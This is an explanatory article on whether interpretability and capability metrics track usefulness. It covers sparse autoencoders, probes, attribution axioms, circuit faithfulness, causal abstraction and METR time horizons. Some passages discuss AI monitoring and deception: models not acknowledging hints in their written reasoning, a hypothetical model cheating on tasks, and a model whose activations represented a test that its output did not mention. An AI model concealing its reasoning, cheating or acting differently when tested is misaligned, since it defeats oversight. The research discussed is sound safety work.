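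The sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong features, a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" features must activate both on text about pigs. It can activate just one if the "pig" feature includes the mammal direction and the "mammal" feature becomes "mammal except pig". The reconstruction is just as good and the SAE is sparser, but anyone using the "mammal" feature to detect mammals will miss pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work on 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A deception feature with similar exceptions would be dangerous to rely on.

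Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means finding the correct features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of four leading SAE designs explained around two-thirds of the variance in the data but found almost none of the true features (3 of 3,200 in one case). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, found 99.9%.

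They then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so these designs could easily miss a hidden goal that rarely affects a model's behavior. The artificial data may be harder than real activations, though, because 20 features at once is a lot for 100 dimensions.

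### Comparisons with random features

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions they had prevented from learning properly. In the "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction starts out random and can't move far during training. On Gemma 2 2B, they measured reconstruction and tested whether a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it. They also tested whether a single feature could detect a known concept, and whether changing features could make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

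| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, but soft-frozen features are not fully random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 along a direction learned from the data. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large enough for substantial learning.

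The stricter comparison fixed the directions completely. Reconstruction then fell to 0.58 and fact editing to around 0.6, so both tests detect some learning. Concept detection was a much worse test, since both kinds of SAE scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, which seems right.

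They also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so features that look meaningful in one must come largely from patterns in the text it reads. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found what a trained model computes.

### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

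In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as a task where they expected SAEs to help. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. An SAE probe uses only the few SAE features that differ most between positive and negative examples. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, such a probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns when data are scarce or unreliable.

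They collected 113 datasets and imagined a researcher who tries five standard methods on each dataset's validation data and keeps the best. With SAE probes as an extra option, this researcher would choose them for 14 of the datasets, but average performance on the test data would fall slightly. An extra option can lower performance only because the researcher relies on validation results and sometimes picks the wrong method. This experiment comes close to measuring decision-usefulness directly.

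SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary probes when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. On a French translation of the text, it scored only 0.64.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that it compared them with too weak a baseline. In their own tests, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could combine information from the whole text and ordinary probes saw only the last token. When ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

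They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better but did not detect concepts significantly better. The team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a problem closer to safety, detecting harmful requests from users. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), then tested the probes on different datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar requests.

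No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they also did well on new requests of the same kind. But they were clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

One of their experiments partly indicates what the missing 0.3 might contain. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered for detecting harm, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown the loss.

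SAEs also did poorly at steering what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on sets of 500 concepts taken from SAE feature descriptions. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made it 0. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). SAEs were not competitive, and even steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept did better.

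Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to SAEs. They matched features to tags people had put on online forum posts, rather than relying on automatic descriptions, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to the fine-tuning method in *AxBench*, but not to prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well, not that a typical one does. Their method also needs labeled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

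### Practical tests can be bad metrics too

Karvonen and colleagues built the SAEBench benchmark because they doubted that reconstruction was enough. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. Larger SAEs generally had better reconstruction but worse feature absorption.

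If those metrics are sound, choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would often give the wrong one. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in two of them. Both delete the features most related to a concept and measure how this affects classifiers. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data with known features, and one of the metrics, at its standard setting, ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs.

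Those are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked. The SAEBench team created both metrics to test whether SAEs separate concepts cleanly, which practitioners care about, but that purpose did not make the metrics valid.

Reconstruction error was the most stable score in Chanin's audit. In a comparison of four similar SAEs, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the SAEs, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable practical test was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' probing task, which uses 113 datasets instead of the five in the original SAEBench test. Researchers can measure reconstruction precisely, but it is weak evidence of usefulness. Most of the practical tests are too noisy to guide small design choices and are better suited to judging whether SAEs are worth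 using at all.

### Why DeepMind's team cut back

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as doing more basic science on SAEs and scaling them to larger models. About a year later, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Reconstruction scores had been improving, which would have been a reason to continue, but the team changed its plans because of the practical tests. It found its own probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the decision alone. Other groups had also reported poor results in probing, steering and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

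The team said in its announcement that it was keeping SAEs as a tool, expected them to be useful in some situations, and still wanted other researchers to work on their known faults. It was also unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. If it isn't, the test partly measured whether the task suited SAEs.

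Still, the practical tests were useful as metrics because they changed what a large team worked on. It is harder to show that the change was correct. The 2026 studies mostly support the team's doubts about the old scores, but nobody knows what the team would have found with another year of work on SAEs.

### Are SAEs better for discovery?

The tasks behind these results arguably favored supervised methods. A linear probe learns from labeled examples of the concept researchers want to detect, while an SAE learns its features without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has a similar advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. These are good reasons not to treat SAEs' worse performance as proof that their features are meaningless. They matter less to a company that needs to detect harmful requests and has labeled examples, since it should use whichever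 method works best.

A stronger reply is that SAEs are meant for finding things nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues had some success with this when they noticed, while preparing their data, that one of the best SAE features for separating harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this problem before training the final probes, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE had also benefited from it.

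Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a period. In a grammar dataset, they used an SAE feature to find sentences that people had wrongly marked as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On mislabeled examples, that single feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels.

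In both cases, though, the researchers later found that they could have reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe. For the AI writing, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still have some advantage because an ordinary probe gives only one direction, while an SAE can break a difference into several features, which often already have descriptions online.

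SAEs have also helped investigators find a model's hidden goal in an exercise, and Smith and colleagues were particularly optimistic about this kind of work. But investigators could also find the goal by searching the dataset, so it is hard to know how much the SAEs helped. A fairer test would give investigators a fixed amount of time and count the real, unsuspected problems they found with and without SAEs.

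### Interpretability tools in late 2026

A newer tool has been tested in roughly that way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model were better at working out what was wrong with it when they had this tool, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. During Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Researchers then corroborated these findings by other methods.

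These autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations. Their training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, yet the descriptions became more informative as training went on. So better reconstruction can accompany better explanations, at least when the information has to be expressed in ordinary language. Anthropic's researchers had to test the explanations separately to establish this, because low reconstruction error alone would not have been enough evidence.

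Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, judged another new tool in a similar way. They improved a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers and compared versions by how reliably each revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had moved over the past year toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but Lindsey gives different reasons, namely that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have misbehaved in ways that urgently need explaining.

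## Can theory say when an explanation is faithful?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the behavior it explains. SAE developers didn't derive their reconstruction scores from a definition of faithfulness, which may be one reason the scores were a weak guide to usefulness. Other researchers have started from a definition.

### Axioms for dividing up a prediction

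Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain why experiments are a poor way to judge these numbers. One common test alters the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But altered images look unnatural, and the score may drop only because the network has never seen anything like them. The researchers had trouble telling a bad method from a misbehaving model or strange data with every test they could think of, so they proposed axioms that a good method should satisfy.

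The two main ones for this purpose compare the input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image:

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- Completeness: the attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

The simplest attribution method, the gradient, violates sensitivity. It measures how steeply the output changes with each feature at x. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 the output rises by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

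IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change.

Shapley values, which come from the economics of sharing costs, also satisfy both axioms. To calculate them, researchers switch the features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, record how much each switch changes the output, and average each feature's changes over every possible order.

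The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike, but Shapley values average over many paths, so the proof doesn't rule them out.

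### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map shows attributions by highlighting the important pixels in an image. If the map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer. In another, they trained networks to memorize shuffled labels.

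Gradient maps changed substantially, so the method passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, barely changed no matter how many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values of the original picture. But the signs of the attributions lost their relationship to the original signs almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the picture could take it for a reasonable explanation of the network, even though randomization had erased most of what the network had learned.

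The gradient therefore fails an axiom but passes the sanity checks. These checks can only rule methods out, like Regnault's test for thermometers and the later random-network checks for SAEs. Their results also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes modified checks that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed these modified checks.

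### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People usually want attributions in order to answer a question about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two such questions. In recourse, someone asks whether raising or lowering a feature would improve their result. In spurious feature detection, someone asks whether the output depends on something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

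Two hypothetical loan models use only income, and both score an applicant with no income at 0.2 and one who earns $50,000 at 0.6. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.4 in both models. The first model's score rises steadily with income, while the second's peaks at 0.8 for an income of $40,000 and is falling by $50,000. The attributions are the same, but a raise would help the applicant who earns $50,000 only under the first model.

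The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, both qualify. With any such method, for any two ways the model might behave near the input, no test that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to tell them apart better than guessing. For example, a test guaranteed to catch 90% of cases where a model relies on the watermark must have a worst-case false-alarm rate of at least 90%.

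The theorem assumes that the models' behavior can vary freely away from the input, as neural networks' behavior usually can, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood the user is asking about. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose attributions do answer these questions, and it doesn't cover people who know something else about the model or its training. It also has no bearing on dividing up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, the task completeness suits best. An insurer who has to itemize a premium may want such a breakdown.

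Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail at this because a distant baseline influences them. The gradient is therefore the better method for this task, even though it violates sensitivity.

A worst-case theorem might describe models that nobody would train, so experiments also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at both tasks in almost every case. Gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

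Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and rerunning the model repeatedly. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a 10-pixel watermark matters, without false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. The theorems are most useful as a warning to people who already rely on attributions. For example, researchers in one study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison. They may have been right, but the values alone didn't justify that conclusion.

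*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that always puts the same one first will misdescribe some of the models.

### Testing a circuit by disabling the rest

Attributions describe how an output depends on the input, while a circuit is a claim about the network's insides. It consists of components and connections that supposedly perform some task. To test it, researchers disable the rest of the network and see how well the circuit does the task alone. This is called ablation, and they have to choose what to put in place of each activation they remove:

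- Zero ablation uses zeros. Zero has no special meaning to the network and may put it in a state it never normally reaches.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, such as the same sentence with different names.

The last two remove information that varies between the inputs and keep what they share, such as basic grammar.

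Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the most studied circuit in a language model. It belongs to GPT-2 and completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The faithfulness score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

score = 100% × (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") / (the same difference in the full model)

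The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating connections instead of whole components gave higher ones. Depending on the combination of choices, the score could be above 100% or below 0%.

Even the order of averaging changed the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 0.4. Averaging these gaps first gives 1.7/2.05, or 83%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 400%, which average about 238%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

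They then looked at tiny models compiled from known programs, where the right answer should be clear. In one, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count. Three automatic methods had failed to fully recover the "true" circuit as defined by zero ablation, but all three perfectly recovered the one defined by resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also choose an ablation. For example, someone who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation.

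### Causal scrubbing

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to derive the replacements from the explanation itself. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behavior. Suppose the claim is that a component carries only one fact, whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Researchers then replace the component's activation with its activation on a random sentence with the names in the same order. If the model gets worse, the component was carrying something else that matters. A full test does this for every part of the explanation at once.

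This test is much stricter than checking that a circuit works on average. But researchers have to treat each path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. The test also doesn't determine how detailed an explanation should be. Someone who claims that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits no swaps, so their explanation passes perfectly. To choose between explanations, researchers still need to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler one.

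### A common standard for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) settles many of these choices by convention. It fixes the altered input that supplies replacement activations for each test input, and it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff. At each size, the score f is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full model.

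They noticed that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined a metric for each. The first is the area under the curve of f, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The second is the average distance between f and 1, which rewards matching the model, including the parts that make it worse at the task. A circuit with f = 1.3 scores very well on the first metric but is off by 0.3 on the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the competition's organizers adopted both metrics. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the second can penalize a method for correctly finding harmful components.

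The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The table compares circuits that edge attribution patching, a popular method, found with different ablations. The match to the known circuit is 1 if the method ranks every true connection above every false one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

| Ablation used to find the circuit | Distance from full GPT-2 (lower is better) | Match to the known circuit (higher is better) |
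|---|---|---|
| Resample, with the benchmark's altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Learned constant values | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

On GPT-2, resampling looks about ten times better than the alternatives. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they score the circuits with the same kind of ablation. Resampling did slightly worse on the model with the known circuit. That is only one small model, but the result suggests that part of the tenfold advantage comes from using the same kind of ablation as the scoring. Common rules let researchers compare methods fairly, but that doesn't show the rules are right.

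### Causal abstraction

A more ambitious definition covers whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, such that changing the variable and changing the matching part have the same effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this definition as a theoretical foundation for studying models' inner workings.

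Mueller and colleagues illustrate the idea with addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children do, by carrying the one:

1. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry variable is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. For 30 + 47, the units add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. If researchers run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but force the carry to 0, the answer becomes 32.
4. They then run the language model on 17 + 25, and replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the swap supports the match.

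Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree. For the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the best match in the benchmark's own tests reached 65%, so this algorithm describes at most part of the model's computation. SAE features were no better than raw neurons for this matching.

Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers first change the coordinates with an alignment map. Most use a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each concept along straight directions, although the definition doesn't require this.

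*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Roughly, if the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table and make each swap produce whatever the algorithm requires.

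The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as alignment maps on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. These maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. With rotations, accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely and came near 100% only after training. Rotations therefore look like the right choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Allowing any map lets researchers confirm whatever explanation they like, but if they allow only rotations, they may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way.

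### Does the explanation predict anything new?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem and compares it to an old argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. The paper keeps causal abstraction as a minimal definition of running an algorithm, but holds that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves a matching puzzle by comparing pairs of shapes and then pairs of faces, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces.

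Sutter and colleagues had already found evidence for this view. Their flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that weren't in the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The benchmark's private test set for this task also uses new names.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that limiting the map to rotations doesn't remove every false match. Suppose one neuron is −3 or 3 depending on the subject's gender, but nothing later in the network uses it. The network chooses the verb using another direction, whose value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A rotation can combine the two into one feature at 45 degrees to both. If researchers replace this feature with its value from a sentence that differs only in gender, the swap can add 3 to both values, which moves the second from −1 to 2 and makes the verb plural. Gender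 would then seem to control the verb, although the network never uses it. Even a perfect abstraction may not determine where the network represents each variable, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026).

### Is written reasoning faithful, or just informative?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people an explanation in plain words. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether these explanations were faithful by asking models the same questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning counted as faithful only if it acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

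In August 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued that such reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense. METR gave models harder hints, which they had to work through before using. The models nearly always did this work in the text, where a reader could see it.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. The strict definition requires the text to report an influence on the answer, and a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. A monitor needs the text to be evidence of whether something is wrong, particularly for behavior so complicated that the model has to plan it in writing.

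Even a score of 25% can be useful. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, admits it in 25% of those cases, and appears to admit it in 1% of honest ones. An apparent admission raises the probability that the model cheated from 10% to 74%, which is enough to justify an investigation. The absence of one lowers it only to about 8%, so it is weak evidence of honesty. METR's argument also depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, which may be less true of the newer models that Lindsey described.

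## Which measures of capability track what AI systems can do?

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how capable it is, and researchers also disagree about how to measure capability. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most principled measure, universal intelligence, which would give one score to any agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them.

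### Universal intelligence

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. An environment could be a guessing game, chess or a whole simulated office. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. An agent therefore scores well by earning rewards in many environments, above all simple ones.

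No one can compute this score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K in general. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one that produces an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that have run for years and might still produce it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish.

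The score also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a 100-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, some choice of language gives it nearly the highest possible score. So the definition doesn't settle which of two agents is more intelligent until someone picks a language.

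In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated a version of the score by testing simple learning agents on short, randomly generated programs. Their estimate would not help a company choose between two coding models, because a software project that takes a million bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000). A system that excelled at the project would add almost nothing to its score.

### Difficulty in human time

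METR based its measure on practical tasks and did not define intelligence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

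The case for measuring capability by how long tasks take human experts is mostly empirical. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's partial explanation is that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

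1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. They generally get the same instructions as the AI.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
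4. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length in minutes, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. α is higher for more capable systems, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Suppose the fitted log-odds of success are 3.6 − 0.6 × log₂(t), where t is the task length in minutes. They reach 0 when log₂(t) = 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Then log₂(t) = (3.6 − 1.39)/0.6 = 3.69, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. On a four-hour task, the system would succeed about 24% of the time. Its 99% horizon would be only 19 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks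 to measure them.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, though they are often misread as the time the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

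### Errors in the estimates

As models improved, METR had fewer tasks that were hard enough for them. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure under other assumptions.

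| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | as low as 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours |

Counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at short tasks as successes improves its record, but lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter while nearly doubling its 80% horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so removing those failures makes it steeper and brings the two horizons closer together.

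A metric derived from axioms would probably have avoided this, because one obvious axiom is that a system's score should never fall when it does better on some tasks and no worse on any. METR's method would satisfy this axiom if every system had the same fixed slope β, since each extra success would then raise α and therefore the horizon. Barry tried a shared slope for a different reason and found that it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the alternatives, so there are both theoretical and predictive reasons for this correction.

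METR knew that its curve was too simple. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves at hard tasks, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit both ends separately. A more flexible curve would be better, but METR wanted a method that was easy to understand.

The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates, which METR uses when it has no valid timings, fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR thinks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The choice of tasks matters even more, often changing the result by a factor of two in either direction.

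Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the growth rate of METR's time horizons much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

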